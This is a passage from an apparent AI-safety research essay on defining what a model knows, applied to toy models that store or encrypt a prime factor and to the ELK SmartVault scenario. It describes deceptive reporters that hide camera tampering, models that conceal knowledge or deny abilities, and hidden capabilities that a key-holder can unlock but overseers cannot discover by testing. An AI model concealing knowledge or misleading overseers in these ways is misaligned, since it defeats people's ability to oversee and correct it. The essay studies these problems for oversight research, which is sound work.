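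The same paper proves that extraction can fail if the program receives outside help. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. If such obfuscators exist for all circuits, no one-way function is extractable when the program that the extractor examines may receive extra information of any polynomial length. This information may itself be a helper program. The extractor receives the helper too, but for some helpers every efficient extractor almost always fails.

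The theorem needs no other assumption, but it is a worst-case result. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues describe the helpers in their proof as contrived. They leave open both the version with separate advice and whether extraction could work with harmless extra information, such as random bits. If the extra information has a fixed maximum length, they can build extractable functions with an explicit extractor, under further assumptions. When they wrote, cryptographers had several candidate obfuscators, all based on strong assumptions.

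Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth later avoided the impossibility result by letting the extractor choose which function in the family the program is run on, as long as the choice looks random. The impossibility proof relies on the extractor having no control over this choice. They left open how to construct such functions from standard assumptions, with an explicit extractor that works on all efficient programs. The idea may still be useful for oversight, because an overseer who holds a model also controls its inputs.

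### Using a secret without possessing it

So far, the prover has been one machine. Kelkar and colleagues point out that a real prover may be several machines with different owners, in which case the usual definition attributes knowledge to the wrong thing.

In their example, Alice keeps her voting key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs programs whose data even the computer's owner can't read. The program inside will use the key to sign a vote only for Bob. Alice can now sell her vote to Mallory, who wants Bob to win, because she can prove that she is unable to vote for anyone else. Kelkar and colleagues call such a key encumbered, meaning that Alice can use it within limits but doesn't possess it.

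Together, Alice and her processor can still pass a proof of knowledge for the key. The extractor succeeds in theory because it has access to the entire prover, including the protected part, but no person could do what it does. Similarly, if two people each hold half of a secret and compute with it jointly, the pair knows the secret by the usual definition, though neither person knows it alone.

Kelkar and colleagues therefore define complete knowledge, which requires an extractor that someone can run in practice. Their proofs can succeed only if the prover passes the secret, unencrypted, to a particular piece of hardware, so that anyone watching that connection can read it. They built one version with a trusted execution environment and another with a Bitcoin-mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted inputs. Sending the secret straight to the verifier isn't always enough, because the verifier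 might run inside protected hardware and receive the secret over an encrypted connection. The proof also shows only that somebody could read the secret. If Alice hires someone else's machine, its owner may learn the key instead of her. The proof is still enough to discourage vote-selling when the same key controls her money.

The boundary of the system matters for Model D too. Before the key arrives, Model D can't decrypt its factor. But if we count Model D and the person who holds the key as one system, an extractor with access to both can recover the factor immediately. An overseer who says that a system lacks some knowledge has to specify which tools, memories and other parties the system includes.

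### Why the definition is strict

Cryptographers exclude hard-to-extract knowledge because they use the definition for tasks where over-attributing knowledge is worse than failing to recognize it. Bellare and Goldreich describe a login system where Alice registers a large number and a square modulo that number. To log in later, she proves that she knows a square root of that square. Over-attribution would let Bob log in as Alice without knowing a square root, whereas wrongly rejecting Alice only means she has to try again.

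Another of their examples is a device that decrypts a message only for someone who has proved they already know what it says. If the device wrongly credited someone with that knowledge, it would reveal the message to them. In both cases, the verifier needs to be sure that a prover who passes the test has the secret, and the extractor provides this assurance.

The definition doesn't let us conclude that a prover that fails lacks the knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich write that it is meant to capture the knowledge a prover demonstrates in the interaction, not everything the prover knows. A person who refuses to answer doesn't demonstrate knowledge of the secret, but may still know it.

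An honest prover wants the verifier to accept, so the verifier loses little by ignoring knowledge that nobody demonstrates. Overseers can't count on an AI to demonstrate what it knows. In the SmartVault, training may produce a reporter that tells people what they would believe anyway and leaves out the facts the owner most needs. An overseer who used the cryptographic definition would rarely credit an AI with knowledge it lacks, but could easily miss knowledge it has.

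### What the definition implies for the four models

We apply the definition to the four models by letting the extractor read a model's weights, choose its inputs and rewind it. We again assume that training has produced each model many times, with different primes each time.

| Model | Does it know the factor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | An extractor that worked on Model A would be an efficient way to factor *N* |
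| B | Yes | The extractor can read the stored factor |
| C | No | No feasible inspection or questioning recovers the factor |
| D, before the key arrives | No | The extractor can't decrypt the stored copy |
| D, after the key arrives | Yes | The extractor can use the key too |

The result for Model A doesn't depend on how the model works inside. Model A is an efficient program built from *N* alone, so anyone who had *N* could build a similar model and run the extractor on it. If the extractor succeeded, they would have factored *N*.

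V-information gave these same results for an efficient reader. In practice, an extractor can find more than a probe, because a probe only reads the activations a model produces, while an extractor can also choose questions and compare the answers. A model that decrypted squares modulo *N* would count as knowing the factor even if every probe of its activations failed.

The results also depend on counting only extractors that the overseer can find. If an extractor's advice could depend on *N* in any way, the advice could be the factor itself, and every model that stores *N* would count as knowing the factor. We would then get the same results as with mutual information, including the implausible one for Model A.

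Model C is the difficult case because it reads messages that it could not read without the factor, yet by the definition it does not know the factor. Cryptographers do not always use "know" this way. Bitansky and colleagues, discussing the program in their impossibility proof, write that the secret "is actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation". By the formal definition, nothing there knows the secret, since no extractor can recover it. They seem to call it known because the computation has to use the secret to produce its output.

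## Knowledge as what the system itself can use

V-information and the cryptographic definition both measure what an outsider can extract from a system, so neither counts Model C as knowing the factor. We could instead look at how the system itself uses a fact. On this view, Model C knows the factor because its behaviour depends on the factor, whether or not anyone else can extract it.

### The criteria in the ELK report

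Christiano and colleagues need such a standard because the breaker in their game has to show that a model gave an answer it knew to be wrong. They list seven features of a case that together would be strong evidence of this. Suppose, for example, that someone has tampered with the SmartVault's camera to hide a theft, and the reporter denies it.

1. The question is clearly about something in the real world. "Has someone tampered with the camera?" means the same thing in this scene as in the training scenes.
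2. The two possible answers are very different, so the case isn't a borderline one.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. People know that tampering can make a camera show a false picture, even if they don't know every way of doing it.
4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could work out the answer themselves, if training rewarded it for doing so.
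5. The fact matters to the task. If nobody had tampered with the camera, the best prediction would be a video of an empty pedestal.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation lowers the AI's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Something in the predictor tracks tampering from scene to scene, and its predictions are more accurate as a result.
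7. The same feature helps in this particular case. The predictor was right to expect a diamond in the picture because of the tampering, and would have been wrong without it.

The first four make sure that a wrong answer isn't just a misunderstanding. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a counterexample about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, because the idea is too vague for any answer to be unambiguously wrong. But the AI doesn't have to think in human terms. Even if it represents a room as constantly changing physical fields, it should be able to say that a chair is the one somebody sat on a minute ago.

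Christiano and colleagues don't offer the list as a definition. A system might know something without meeting all seven criteria, and they have no general way to test for the criteria. They also accept that a case could meet every criterion and still not seem to involve knowledge, and that the builder could then argue that the model doesn't know. They think the list is good enough for now because every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew.

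The fifth and seventh criteria depend on what would happen if the fact were different, but the smaller prime factor of 8,633 could not have been anything but 89. We therefore have to adjust these two criteria to apply the list to the factor of *N*. We can again imagine many training runs, each with its own primes and with senders who use the matching *N*.

Model B then passes because its stored number matches the true factor in every run, and changing that number from 89 to 83 would make the messages decrypt to nonsense. Model C also passes, since the sixth criterion requires only that a suitable feature exist, not that anyone be able to find it. Model A fails because nothing in it that is correlated with the factor helps it with the messages.

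Model D is harder to judge before the key arrives. If training sometimes supplied the key, the encrypted copy of the factor lowered Model D's loss, which satisfies the sixth criterion. But on an input without the key, Model D would do the same thing whatever the factor was, so it fails the seventh criterion. The criteria aren't necessary conditions, so failing one doesn't show that Model D lacks the knowledge.

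A further problem arises if Model A also sends its own messages, encrypted with *N*. It doesn't need the factor for this, just as anyone can snap an open padlock shut without the key. But the recipients can decrypt the messages only if *N* is the product of their own primes. The stored *N* is perfectly correlated with the smaller factor, and the model does better because of this correlation, since recipients with different primes couldn't read the same messages. Model A now seems to meet the last three criteria although it has no way of finding the factor. The same would be true of any computer that encrypts a message with somebody else's public number.

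*N* determines the factor, so correlation alone can't show that the model is helped by the correlation with *N* rather than the correlation with the factor. The criteria leave out how much computation it would take to get from the useful feature to the fact.

### Knowledge that nobody uses

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to turn the link between knowledge and action into a test. He proposed measuring a system's knowledge of its surroundings by how much worse it does after a sudden move to different surroundings than it would have done there from the start. For example, suppose a go-kart's computer sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. If we froze the world and replaced the right turn with a left turn, the go-kart would handle it worse than if it had approached a left turn in the ordinary way. The switch would make no difference to a simpler go-kart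 that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself.

This test handles a case that mutual information gets wrong. If the simpler go-kart also records all its sensor data on a hard drive, it carries a great deal of information about the course, but it still drives the same way after the switch, so the test doesn't count the recording as knowledge. The test also separates Model A from Models B and C. If we moved Model B or Model C to a world where senders use a different *N*, it could no longer read the messages, though a copy trained there could. Model A can't read them in either world.

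Flint nevertheless gives up the test because of a counterexample in which a ship accurately maps a coastline and then sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this test no knowledge accumulated on board, but a visitor would have seen the knowledge being written down. Charlie Steiner replied that we call the map knowledge because we expect people nearby to be able to read maps, even before anyone reads one. A definition that allowed for this would have to consider who might read the map.

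The lost map resembles a network that stores the number 89 where none of its later steps read it. It would be odd to deny that the network contains the information, but an overseer may not need to worry about it unless the network starts to use it after further training, or another program does.

The ship is a problem only for definitions that require knowledge to actually be used. In the discussion of his earlier post on mutual information, Flint said he wanted to know what an AI has the capacity to act on. For example, he might switch off a robot vacuum cleaner that had acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. He would be less concerned if it had only recorded some videos of people, even if somebody could in principle work out human psychology from them. He doubted that simplicity makes the difference, because marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path are very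 simple but much less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics.

A definition based on capacity gives the right answer about the ship, because the crew could have steered by the map. But the definition also needs a limit on computation. With enough computing power, a vacuum cleaner might derive a theory of psychology from its videos, and Model A could factor *N* given enough time.

### Telling beliefs from other representations

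Even an overseer who could read everything inside a model would have to work out which parts are the model's own beliefs. One reader of the ELK report pointed out that a predictor guarding a diamond may also keep track of what the thief and a security guard believe, and what later observers would conclude. In most scenes these beliefs agree with what the predictor itself believes about the room. A reporter trained on such scenes might learn to read out the guard's beliefs, and would then give the wrong answer whenever the guard was fooled.

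Looking for representations that the model uses doesn't remove this difficulty, because the predictor uses its representation of the guard's beliefs to predict what the guard will do. The seventh criterion can show that the predictor takes account of tampering that the guard has missed, but it doesn't show an overseer where in the network to look.

The same reader also worried about beliefs that a model never represents explicitly. Viewers can usually tell how much time has passed between two scenes of a film, even though this is rarely stated. A reporter may have to interpret a model in the same way, and could go too far, like a student who writes a book report after skipping several chapters and guessing what happened in them.

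Suppose a model stores *N* and 186, the sum of *N*'s two prime factors, but neither prime. Two numbers with the sum 186 and the product 8,633 differ by √(186² − 4 × 8,633) = √64 = 8, so they must be 89 and 97. It seems fair to credit this model with knowing the factor 89. But we could also derive 89 from *N* alone, as Model A could in principle, so we need a reason to accept one derivation and reject the other.

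Aaronson suggests one in his reply to some philosophers who have claimed that a waterfall could count as playing chess if its states were suitably labeled. He answers that anyone who wanted chess moves from a waterfall would need a program to translate chess positions into states of the water and back, and that this program would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them uses too little computing power to solve the problem on its own. Getting from 186 to 89 takes a few steps of arithmetic, and this is true even for enormous primes. A translator that got from *N* alone to 89 would have to do the factoring, so we would learn nothing about Model A from it.

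### Logical omniscience and algorithmic knowledge

Philosophers and logicians call the more general form of this problem logical omniscience, a name that comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Under the standard logic of knowledge, anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. This implies that Model A knows the factor, and also that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Aaronson describes the challenge as finding an account of knowledge that lets people learn new things by thinking alone.

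The standard logic is still useful. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, explain that the designer of a computer network can use it to describe what follows from the information at each machine, without supposing that the machine works any of it out. They call this implicit knowledge. But an agent that acts on its knowledge has to be able to compute it, so they define a second kind. They divide an agent's state into an algorithm A and the remaining data ℓ. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of a statement φ if

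A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm can also return "No", which means the agent doesn't know φ, or "?", which means the agent can't compute whether it knows φ. An algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. An algorithm that always returns "?" is therefore sound but useless. In blackjack, a novice and an expert may see the same cards but know different things, because the expert has a better algorithm.

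Halpern and colleagues make the algorithm part of the agent's state and count only the one that the agent actually uses at the time. This avoids a problem that also came up with extractors. If one program always says "Yes" and another always says "No", one of them will be right about any particular fact, but an agent could run both without knowing which to believe.

Halpern and colleagues apply the idea to encrypted messages. An agent with the secret key has explicit knowledge of what the messages say, while an agent without it has only implicit knowledge, which is probably of no practical use. Models B and C, which can decrypt, therefore have explicit knowledge of the messages. Model A, which lacks the factor, has only implicit knowledge, as does Model D until its own key arrives. Halpern and colleagues add that a key can count as part of either the data or the decryption algorithm, and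 that the right choice depends on the application.

*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* develops a special case in which the agent's algorithm tries to derive each statement using fixed rules. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the agent explicitly knows only what it can feasibly derive.

But these definitions apply to statements, and some statements are much easier to check than to find. If we ask Model A whether 89 divides 8,633, it can do the division and return "Yes". The same method would work for numbers of any practical length. Model A therefore has algorithmic knowledge that 89 is a factor of *N*, although it couldn't have produced 89 if we had only asked for the factors.

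Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by calculating (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9. Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. Yet the same fact settles both questions. If someone can answer one but not the other, it isn't clear whether we should say they know that fact.

### Knowing how to answer

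Aaronson suggests that knowledge often consists of having an efficient way to answer a whole family of questions. When we ask whether someone knows Spanish, for example, we want to know whether they can handle a huge range of sentences in a reasonable time.

Aaronson reaches this view partly through an example about prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one prime, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would say that the phrase broke the record. Aaronson proposes that the difference is that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no provably fast method for the second. "The smaller prime factor of *N*" is the same kind of description, and Model A can form it without having the number.

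Stalnaker's two questions now belong to different families, because people can quickly check a product but can't quickly find prime factors. For our models, a useful family is "What does this message say?", asked about any message encrypted with *N*. Models B and C have a fast method for answering it. Model A has none, even if it sends encrypted messages of its own. This gives the same verdicts as the ELK criteria but avoids their mistake about the sender.

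Aaronson raises three objections to his proposal. One is that it may only move the problem, because an agent that knows every efficient method could never learn a new one. He answers that an agent may have a method without realizing what it is good for. He adds that the proposal still explains why nobody knows the factors of some large numbers, since there may be no fast way to find them.

A single question also belongs to many families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number has smaller factors, but easy if the number ends in 0. A person who is asked about 432,150 will therefore know the answer only if they notice that it ends in 0. The choice of family also matters for Model B, which can state the factor of this particular *N* but can't factor other numbers of the same length.

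The last objection is that efficiency describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, but any single problem takes a fixed number of steps. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and so technically efficient. Aaronson answers from experience that such absurd constants are rare. He doesn't think complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he isn't sure anyone can solve it.

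### Access for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, build on Stalnaker's idea that information can be accessible for some purposes but not others. They compare a phone book with a reverse phone book, which contains the same information but is ordered by number. Only the reverse phone book lets a reader quickly find out whose number is 545-3899.

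People's memories work in a similar way. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". The answer is "dreamt". Most readers already know how to spell it and would agree at once if told that it ends in "MT", but they can't use this knowledge to answer the question until the word comes to mind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. He describes the player's problem as one of access, not ignorance.

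Elga and Rayo therefore replace a single list of beliefs with an access table, which shows what information a person can use in each kind of situation. A person has access to information if it is available quickly when needed, even if they haven't stored it explicitly, just as a book buyer may not care whether a shop keeps a book in stock or prints it to order. By this standard, the model that stores 186 has access to the factor.

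In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo explain why a single set of beliefs is not enough to describe a person. Suppose a person's confidence never falls when they take an obvious logical step. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then they must be at least as confident in Aₙ as in A₁, however surprising Aₙ is. A long calculation may consist entirely of obvious steps, such as trying the primes in turn until one divides 8,633. Someone whose beliefs respected each step would already be sure that the first prime to do so is 89. Elga and Rayo avoid this by allowing a person to have different degrees of confidence in different situations.

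They also describe a logic problem that Dr Watson has seconds to solve before a bomb goes off. The answer is on a note beside him. Looking at the note is plainly reasonable, but standard decision theory implies that he is already certain of the answer and has nothing to gain by looking. Similarly, a theory on which Model A knows every consequence of *N* can't explain why telling it the factor would help it read messages.

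The table below treats the four models the same way. It assumes that all four store *N* and that Model D's key hasn't arrived, except in the last row, where the key comes with the message.

| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a number that someone proposes as a factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State the factor when asked | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read an encrypted message | No | Yes | Yes | No |
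| Read an encrypted message that comes with Model D's key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model C can use the factor in one way but not in another, and the same happens in people. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with impaired visual recognition who couldn't say how a slot was tilted, or hold a card at the same angle, but could put the card straight into the slot. They also mention that cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, though few can explain this and most say the opposite when asked how they turn. The cyclists' actions and reports rely on contrary information, much as a predictor can account for tampering while the reporter's answer is that none occurred.

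Some failures to use information are not of this kind. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two rival explanations, divided belief and limited access. A person who can't think of "dreamt" may need only a reminder, whereas Model A would need an enormous calculation. An access table records "No" for both, so it doesn't show how much it would take to change each answer.

### Which tasks count for Model D

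The table distinguishes Model D from Model A even before either receives the key, because they would respond differently to an input that contains it. The remaining question is whether this difference amounts to knowledge.

Elga and Rayo suggest that people believe something if their access table predicts enough of the behaviour we ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. If we apply this standard to knowledge, Model D doesn't know the factor before the key arrives, because it can't state the factor or use it to read anything. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that access in at least one situation is enough for belief. Applied to knowledge, that rule would mean that Model D knows the factor, but also that Model A does, because someone could send it the factor.

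We could repair the simpler rule by excluding situations that themselves supply the fact. This rules out the message that tells Model A the factor, but seems to allow Model D's key, which reveals nothing about the factor on its own. With a one-time pad, though, the encrypted copy and the key are each useless alone, and a model could store either one and receive the other. If we set *N* aside, we therefore have no more reason to say that the factor was in Model D all along than that it was in the message that brought the key. With an ordinary 128-bit key, by contrast, most of the information is already in Model D's encrypted copy.

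Deciding how finely to divide up the situations is also difficult. Elga and Rayo want the divisions to be fine enough to account for what a person does, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. If they are too fine, the table becomes a long list of separate reactions that explains very little. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so someone explaining Model D's everyday behaviour could reasonably leave it out of the table.

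For an overseer's purposes, though, the last row belongs in the table whenever someone who can send messages to Model D might have the key. Anyone with the key can cause that rare situation at will, and the overseer can't discover it by trying inputs, because they would have to guess the key.

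## Whether crediting too much knowledge is the safer error

Nearly all the definitions so far count Model B as knowing the factor, but they disagree about Models A and C, and about Model D before it receives its key. Overseers might not need to settle these disagreements if one kind of mistake does much less harm than the other. If crediting a model with knowledge it lacks only wastes some effort, while overlooking knowledge it has could let a dangerous plan through, overseers could use the broadest definition available and accept the waste.

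This argument has come up briefly in discussions of ELK, where the reasoning was that a reporter does no harm by telling people more than the predictor knew. The step-by-step version below is a reconstruction.

### The argument

An oversight method covers a fact, as we will use the word, if it allows overseers to take that fact into account when they judge the model's actions. The argument has three premises:

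1. An oversight method must cover every fact that its overseers attribute to the model.
2. A method that covers a set of facts also covers every smaller set within it.
3. If overseers wrongly leave out a fact, it may be one that the model acts on.

Overseers who aren't sure whether a model knows something should therefore assume that it does. If they are wrong, their method covers more than it needed to.

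The definition matters for premise 1, because a broader definition gives the method more to cover. But overseers can sometimes protect themselves against a fact without learning it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that five years later leads a viewer to devote their life to making paperclips. Their reporter answers only questions that people already understand, so it might never reveal how the advertisement works. Their tentative solution is to compare possible futures. The viewer has no strong preference in advance about which advertisement to watch, and in almost all the futures where they watch a different one, they think a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad. This gives them a reason to distrust the one future where they think otherwise, even if nobody can say what the advertisement did. Christiano and colleagues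 say that finding out whether this solution is viable will take much more work. If it is, an oversight method could safely leave some facts out.

Premise 2 is almost a matter of logic. If a method gives overseers the factor in all four of our models, it gives them the factor in whichever models really know it. But this works only if the models credited with knowledge include every model that really has it, and a definition can be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. The cryptographic definition credits a network with the number 89 even if none of its later steps read that number, yet it doesn't credit Model C with a factor that the model uses constantly. An overseer who adopted this definition as a precaution would make both errors. Mutual information avoids the problem, at least for our four models, because it credits all of them with knowing the factor.

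The extra facts also have to be harmless. A true answer that the predictor never worked out does no damage and may be useful. But if overseers believe a model knows something, they may train it to stop answering "I don't know", and a model that doesn't know would then have to guess. Model A would be choosing among more than 10¹⁴⁷ primes of 150 digits. Overseers could catch a wrong factor by doing the division, but they have no such check on a guess about what is happening behind a camera.

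Premise 3 is the reason for treating the two errors differently, and Model C is the obvious example. A fact can also matter when the model doesn't act on it. For example, a thief might fool the SmartVault's camera without any help from the vault's AI, and the predictor may predict this. The owner would want to know about the theft, even though the system has no reason to stop it because the video will look perfect anyway.

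Model A can't use its factor at all, and we can be as sure of this as we are that factoring is hard. The argument gives overseers a reason to be cautious about facts a model might be able to use, but no reason to credit it with a fact they are confident it can't use.

### What a larger set costs

Any method that covers the larger set of facts also covers the smaller one. But each fact we add to the standard may rule out some methods, and eventually none may be left.

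Besides limiting the compute used for training, Christiano and colleagues require the new model to run in about the same time as the original and do its ordinary task about as well. If a broad definition credited Model A with knowing the factor, no reporter, honest or dishonest, could meet the standard within these limits. The standard would therefore not help the owner choose between a direct translator and a human simulator.

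Even knowledge that a model plainly uses can be expensive to explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the explaining system would cost significantly more to train. An overseer who insisted on understanding everything that goes into a prediction might therefore have to spend much more than the prediction alone would cost.

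They make the standard less demanding partly by requiring a reporter to answer only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. For example, suppose we ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. The reporter doesn't have to decide whether the result counts as a real strawberry or teach us how the AI made it. It could say that something happened which is beyond our understanding, but it mustn't tell us that somebody picked the strawberry from a plant. This rule excludes many facts from the standard without defining knowledge. It doesn't exclude Model A's factor, though, because "What is the smaller prime factor of *N*?" is a clear question.

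Another option is to define knowledge with a limit on computation. One proposal from ELK discussions counts a fact as known if a short, fast program can work it out from a record of the model's computation. The program's length plus the logarithm of its running time must stay below some limit. The program need not always answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. Overseers who wanted to be more cautious could then raise the limit as far as their resources allowed.

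The logarithm makes this definition generous. With length in bits and logarithms to base 2, a search through all 2¹²⁸ possible keys adds only 128 to the total, the same as making the program 128 bits longer. A limit that allows moderately long programs could therefore credit Model D with knowing the factor before the key arrives, although nobody could finish the search. The definition can also be too strict. If a model relies on an internal estimate that is right 95% of the time, a program that reads out the estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the model gets no credit for the estimate.

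### Weighing false alarms against misses

Decision theory offers a way to make the trade-off exact. Let p be the probability that a model knows a certain fact. If overseers attribute the fact to the model and the model doesn't know it, they have raised a false alarm, which costs c. If they don't attribute it and the model does know it, they have a miss, which costs L. The expected cost of attributing the fact is (1 − p)c, and the expected cost of not attributing it is pL. Attributing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

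p > c / (c + L)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Suppose the probability that the model knows a fact is one in a thousand. Ignoring the fact then has an expected loss of 10, while attributing it to the model has an expected loss of just under 1, so overseers should attribute it even though the model almost certainly doesn't know it.

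The rule requires a probability that the model knows the fact, which is hard to interpret while the definition of knowledge is in dispute. We described Model A ourselves, so we are uncertain only about whether to call what it contains knowledge. It seems better to let p be the probability that the model will act on the fact, because that is what causes the harm. For Model A this is practically zero, so under the rule overseers should not credit it with knowing the factor. For Model C it is 1. For Model D it is the probability that someone will send the key. If that is one in a thousand, overseers should treat Model D as if it already knew the factor, and if it is one in a million, they can ignore the encrypted copy. With this definition of p, the rule gives sensible answers for all four models, but only because it no longer depends on which of them have knowledge.

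A low threshold causes trouble when overseers apply it to many facts at once. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 plans, and exactly one relies on a dangerous fact that the overseers haven't seen. The overseers flag every plan that may depend on a hidden fact, but they have time to examine only ten of the flagged plans thoroughly. The table assumes that they always flag the bad plan and pick the ten at random.

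| Plans flagged | Chance that a flagged plan is the bad one | Chance of finding the bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

If overseers credit the model with knowing everything its data imply, they will flag all 1,000 plans, because every plan has some implication that nobody has worked out. Picking ten of the flagged plans then gives them a 1% chance of finding the bad one, the same as if they had flagged none.

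The rule also treats the loss from a false alarm as fixed, but it depends on the definition. A loss of 1 might be reasonable if overseers can settle the matter by examining the plan. If nobody can extract the fact, examining the plan won't help, and overseers can only accept or reject it. The loss from a false alarm is then the full value of the rejected plan.

With one bad plan in 1,000, accepting a plan has an expected loss of 10. If a good plan is worth 1, the overseers should reject every plan, which amounts to switching the system off. If a good plan is worth 100, the threshold rises to 100/10,100, or about 0.01, and they should accept every plan, including the bad one. The attribution doesn't help them tell the plans apart in either case. A larger L doesn't help either. If the loss is 10¹⁰ for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the threshold is about 10⁻¹⁰, and it is hard to imagine anyone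 being confident that a probability is lower than that.

False alarms do little harm when people can discard the doubtful case. Christiano and colleagues want to keep mistakes out of the data that trains the reporter, and one of their suggestions is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's label might be wrong. The person may then often decide not to label the scene. This is acceptable to them as long as a reasonable number of confident labels remain, so the critic can err towards raising doubts. But if it raised a convincing doubt about every scene, no labels would be left to train the reporter.

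### Four uses of attribution

How bad each error is depends on how people use the attribution. The argument for crediting too much knowledge is strongest when people are setting a standard for oversight methods, because they don't yet know which models the training will produce or which facts those models will use. It therefore makes sense for the standard to include more than any one model is likely to need. A sensible standard would cover Model C's factor, and Model D's if somebody might have the key, but not Model A's.

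An oversight standard can sometimes cover a fact without requiring overseers to extract it. If training could get Model C to report what each message says, overseers could judge its response to the messages without seeing the number 89. Requiring the number would make the standard harder to meet and might not make anyone safer.

Crediting a model with too much knowledge does more damage when people accuse it of dishonesty. Suppose Models A and B are both asked for the factor and both reply that they don't know it. Model B's reply is false. If mutual information counts as knowledge, Model A's reply is also false, as the same reply would be from any other model that stores *N*. If overseers penalised both replies equally, they would train Model A to make up an answer, and an accusation of dishonesty would no longer distinguish a model that conceals the factor from one that can't find it.

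Model C can't state the factor, so its claim not to know the factor is at least debatable. But if it also denies being able to read the messages, its behaviour shows that the denial is false. Overseers could accuse it of that false denial without deciding whether it knows the factor.

A model may also leave out a great deal without being dishonest. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced one of his neurons. They would accept "randomness" as an AI's explanation, since people don't expect more detail. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine in Bob's brain works out the answer and makes him say "Paris", the AI would be unambiguously wrong to explain that he learned it in school. The AI may know about the machines in both cases, but its explanation contradicts something people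 understand only in the second.

When people rely on a model's judgement, crediting it with too much knowledge becomes the dangerous error. Suppose a hospital uses a model trained on the medical literature to check prescriptions. Two papers together imply that a certain pair of drugs is dangerous, but the model has never connected the papers. A doctor who thinks there is a 1% chance of danger asks the model, and it gives no warning. If the model warned her in 99 out of 100 dangerous cases and never gave false warnings, its silence would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.01%. But it never made the connection, so the chance is still 1%. If she assumed the model knew everything its training data imply, she would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 100.

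An honest reporter has the same limitation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person planning an attack on the SmartVault might think of a trick that fools even the predictor, in which case the direct translator would also give a wrong answer. So when the owner checks whether the predictor has left something out, they should allow that it may know about tampering they can't see. But when it honestly reports no tampering, they shouldn't assume it would have noticed any. Cryptographers prefer a strict definition of knowledge for much the same reason.

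The fourth use is assessing misuse, which means estimating what an attacker with limited resources could get out of a model. Suppose the developers of Model D publish it with its encrypted factor. If the key has 128 bits, a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the key has 40 bits, a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 18 minutes. The two versions behave the same until they are given the key, and they contain the same knowledge by any definition that ignores how much computation extraction takes, but an ordinary attacker could get the factor only from the version with the 40-bit key.

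An assessor also has to consider what the attacker could do without the model. Model A adds nothing for someone who already has *N*. Model C may add a lot even though nobody can extract its factor, because an attacker who controls the model can use it to read messages. The assessor should use the attacker's budget, not the overseers', because the attacker may have more time or may already have the key. Similarly, developers who try to make a model forget dangerous information have to consider whether someone could recover it with the resources they have. It is reasonable to credit a model with any knowledge that could be extracted within the largest budget an attacker is likely to have. Crediting it with more only keeps useful models from people who would have used them safely.

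### Refuting a method and certifying an overseer

Christiano has used both a strict and a generous standard for crediting a system with knowledge. In the ELK game, he and his colleagues let the breaker win only with a case in which the model unambiguously knows that its answer is wrong. In his earlier post *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks what it would take for an overseer to be at least as well informed as the system it oversees. There he wants to be "generous" and requires the overseer to compete with every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the system.

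For example, we could interpret a chess program as trying to win or as trying to look like a human player, then work out what it must believe about the rules in the first case or about people in the second. Christiano doesn't choose between these interpretations, and the overseer has to do at least as well as both. He also gives the example of a program that outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, which is prime. If it would have output 0 had the number been composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. He isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, because it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been different.

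The two standards are compatible because they suit different jobs. A critic can refute an oversight method with a single fact that the model knows and the method misses. Since the method's defender can always reply that the model didn't really know it, the critic should choose a fact that every plausible definition of knowledge would count. To certify an overseer, the defender has to show that it misses nothing the model knows. That means covering every fact that any plausible definition would count, because a critic can always object using a broader definition.

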